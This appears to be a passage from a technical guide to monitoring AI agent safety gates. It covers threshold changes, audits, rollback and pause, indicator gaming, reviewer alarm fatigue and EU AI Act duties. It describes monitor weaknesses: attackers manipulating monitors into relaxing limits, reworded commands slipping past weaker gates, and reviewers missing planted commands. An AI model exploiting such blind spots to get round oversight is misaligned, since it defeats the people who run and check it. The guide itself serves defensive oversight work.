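| Stricter threshold | The misses score just below the threshold | More harmless work blocked | Interventions rise and the near-miss share falls |
| Rollback | A new version caused the problem | Loss of the new version's improvements | Scores and interventions return towards their old levels |
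| Pause | The potential harm is severe | Lost service, and any harm caused by inaction | Near misses stop because nothing runs |

#### A larger audit sample

This step takes the least work and should usually come first. But if the small operator doubles the fraction of near misses it finds, its weekly count doubles too. It has to double k at the same time, or the audit will appear to confirm the alarm that prompted it. Estimates weighted by selection probability don't have this problem.

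#### A stricter threshold

Suppose the large operator responds to the fall in recall by also blocking the 10,000 highest-scoring actions that the gate used to allow. These include 160 of the 200 misses. Near misses fall from 180 to 36 a week and harms from 20 to 4, but the gate blocks an extra 9,840 harmless actions. Some affected users will look for ways around the gate.

The near-miss share is now 36 / (36 + 960) = 3.6%, lower than the 4.5% in the original healthy week. The alarm would clear even though the estimator is as bad as before. To track the estimator, the operator should keep calculating what the miss rate would have been at the old threshold, using labels from the newly blocked actions.

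A stricter threshold barely helps if the additional misses have ordinary low scores. In that case, blocking the same 10,000 actions would stop only the usual 40 of the 200 misses. So the operator should check the scores of the known misses before moving the threshold.

Marín and Chaudhary argue that automatic responses should only ever tighten the limits on an agent, with a shutdown as the last resort. Otherwise an attacker could manipulate the monitor into relaxing them. But this means each false alarm leaves the system stricter. With 20 charts that each produce a false alarm every 270 weeks, the limits would tighten without cause about every 14 weeks, so someone has to review the changes and reverse the unnecessary ones. Marín and Chaudhary have not yet tested their design empirically. They call it conservative, but its rule for learning thresholds penalises a false positive twice as heavily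 as a missed anomaly, which would favour looser thresholds.

#### Rollback

A rollback works if the problem came from a version the operator controls. It can't undo a change in what users or attackers do, and the old estimator may perform worse on current traffic than it did when it was new. Before switching, the operator can check this by running the old version on last week's logged actions. If an outside supplier changed a tool, the operator may have to disable it because there is no earlier version to restore.

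After a rollback or repair, the operator should start a new chart. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes a "head start", in which the total begins at half the limit instead of zero, in case the repair has failed. With a limit of 4, the small operator would start at 2. If recall is still 80%, the alarm goes off after 3.3 weeks on average instead of 5.4. If the repair worked, the average time to a false alarm falls only from about 22 years to 21.

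#### Pause

A pause prevents harm from new actions but leaves tasks unfinished, which can be dangerous, as with the household robot that left a pot on the stove. The operator needs a safe way to end each task before stopping the system. Pausing only the affected tool or type of action leaves fewer tasks unfinished.

A pause also removes the data that would show whether the problem remains. If someone enters zeros in the chart during the pause, the total will fall from 3 to 0 in three weeks, as if the gate had recovered. The operator should suspend the chart and use seeded cases and replays of old logs to decide when to resume.

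#### A rule written in advance

The small operator could set two alarm levels. When the total reaches 2, which happens about once in 62 weeks with a healthy gate, the operator doubles the audit sample. When the total reaches 3, the operator sends 300 seeded cases through the gate and requires human approval for the type of action involved in the near misses. If the gate blocks fewer than 90% of the seeded cases, the operator rolls back the latest change, or pauses that type of action if there is nothing to roll back.

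Some events should raise an alert regardless of the chart. Rogerson and Yamada point out that for certain biological agents, a single case is enough to raise an alert without a statistical system. A near miss that could have endangered lives should do the same. The rule should also name who can order a pause at night or during a product launch, so that someone on duty has the authority to act on an alarm.

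### When people are judged by the indicators

An indicator becomes less reliable once someone's pay or reputation depends on it. In the earlier evidence from construction and aviation, lower incident numbers sometimes went with more deaths, which suggests that people can improve a safety figure without improving safety.

#### Fewer reports

The easiest way to lower the near-miss count is to report fewer near misses or label borderline cases harmless. Aviation reduces underreporting by protecting people who report. In the United States, pilots, controllers and mechanics can report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA generally doesn't penalise someone who broke a rule unintentionally and filed a report within ten days. The protection excludes accidents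 and crimes.

An AI company could let staff report near misses to a team outside the product's management, and promise not to punish honest mistakes. The alarm should still rely on random audits, because the number of reports depends on how willing people are to file them. To detect mislabelling, a second reviewer can recheck a random sample of the cases the first reviewer called harmless.

#### Fewer interventions

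Product teams have a reason to reduce interventions, because users complain about them. Suppose a team has to cut interventions by 10% and raises the threshold until the 1,000 lowest-scoring blocked actions pass. If 20 of these are harmful, the gate's misses rise from 50 to 70 a week and harms rise from 5 to 7, a 40% increase.

The operator can prevent this by pairing every target for interventions with a limit on the miss rate. Anyone who proposes a new threshold should first apply it to past logs and report how many known harmful actions it would let through. The final decision should belong to someone whose performance review doesn't depend on the number of interventions.

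#### Reviewers who stop reading

People learn to ignore alarms when they get many false ones. If 20 indicators are checked weekly and each has a 5% false alarm rate, the operator gets about 104 false alarms in two years. If the gate fails once in that time, a reviewer who dismisses every alarm without reading it is right about 99% of the time.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that human review can continue in name after reviewers have lost the time, evidence or authority to challenge the system. They present no new data, but Anthropic's test supports part of their argument, since testers caught fewer planted commands late in a session.

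For high-stakes decisions, Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that the person responsible write a justification in their own words. This is practical for a few alarms a month, but with hundreds a day people will paste in the same sentence each time, so reducing the number of alarms has to come first.

The operator can also test its reviewers by triggering an alarm without warning them. It feeds results from a deliberately weakened estimator into the dashboard and records how long they take to begin the agreed checks. If nobody responds for three weeks, the small operator's real detection delay is about seven weeks instead of four.

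### Published alarm rules and legal duties

The alarm rules that Anthropic and OpenAI have published, such as Claude Code's limits on blocked actions and OpenAI's deadline for sending serious alerts to human reviewers, apply to individual agents. They can stop an agent that keeps trying something dangerous, but they aren't designed to detect a fall in recall spread over thousands of sessions. Such a fall can make Anthropic's limits trigger less often, because a weaker gate lets a reworded command through after fewer blocks. Detecting the fall requires an additional limit on a rate, such as misses per 1,000 harmful actions.

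The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. Under Article 72, providers must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on each system's performance throughout its life. Organisations that use such a system must also monitor how it operates. If they have reason to believe that it presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

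The Act doesn't set numerical alarm limits for harm estimators. It separately requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, when a system has led to harm such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. Most near misses therefore don't have to be reported, although a provider can include them in its monitoring plan. Many coding agents and chatbots also don't count as high-risk systems.

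Perren and colleagues compare two ways to set thresholds for automated vehicles. Manufacturers can each set thresholds that suit their own system and operating conditions, but their results are then hard to compare. A regulator can set common thresholds, but small differences in operating conditions may change the risk so much that the same threshold means different things. Perren and colleagues suggest starting with the manufacturers' thresholds and moving to common ones as data accumulate. They say the regulator needs detailed evidence justifying each threshold's value under either approach.

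For harm estimators, that evidence could include the claim behind each limit, the expected number of false alarms, how long it would take to detect a stated degradation, and the results of tests with seeded cases. An auditor could then check whether the alarm went off when it should have and whether anyone carried out the agreed response.
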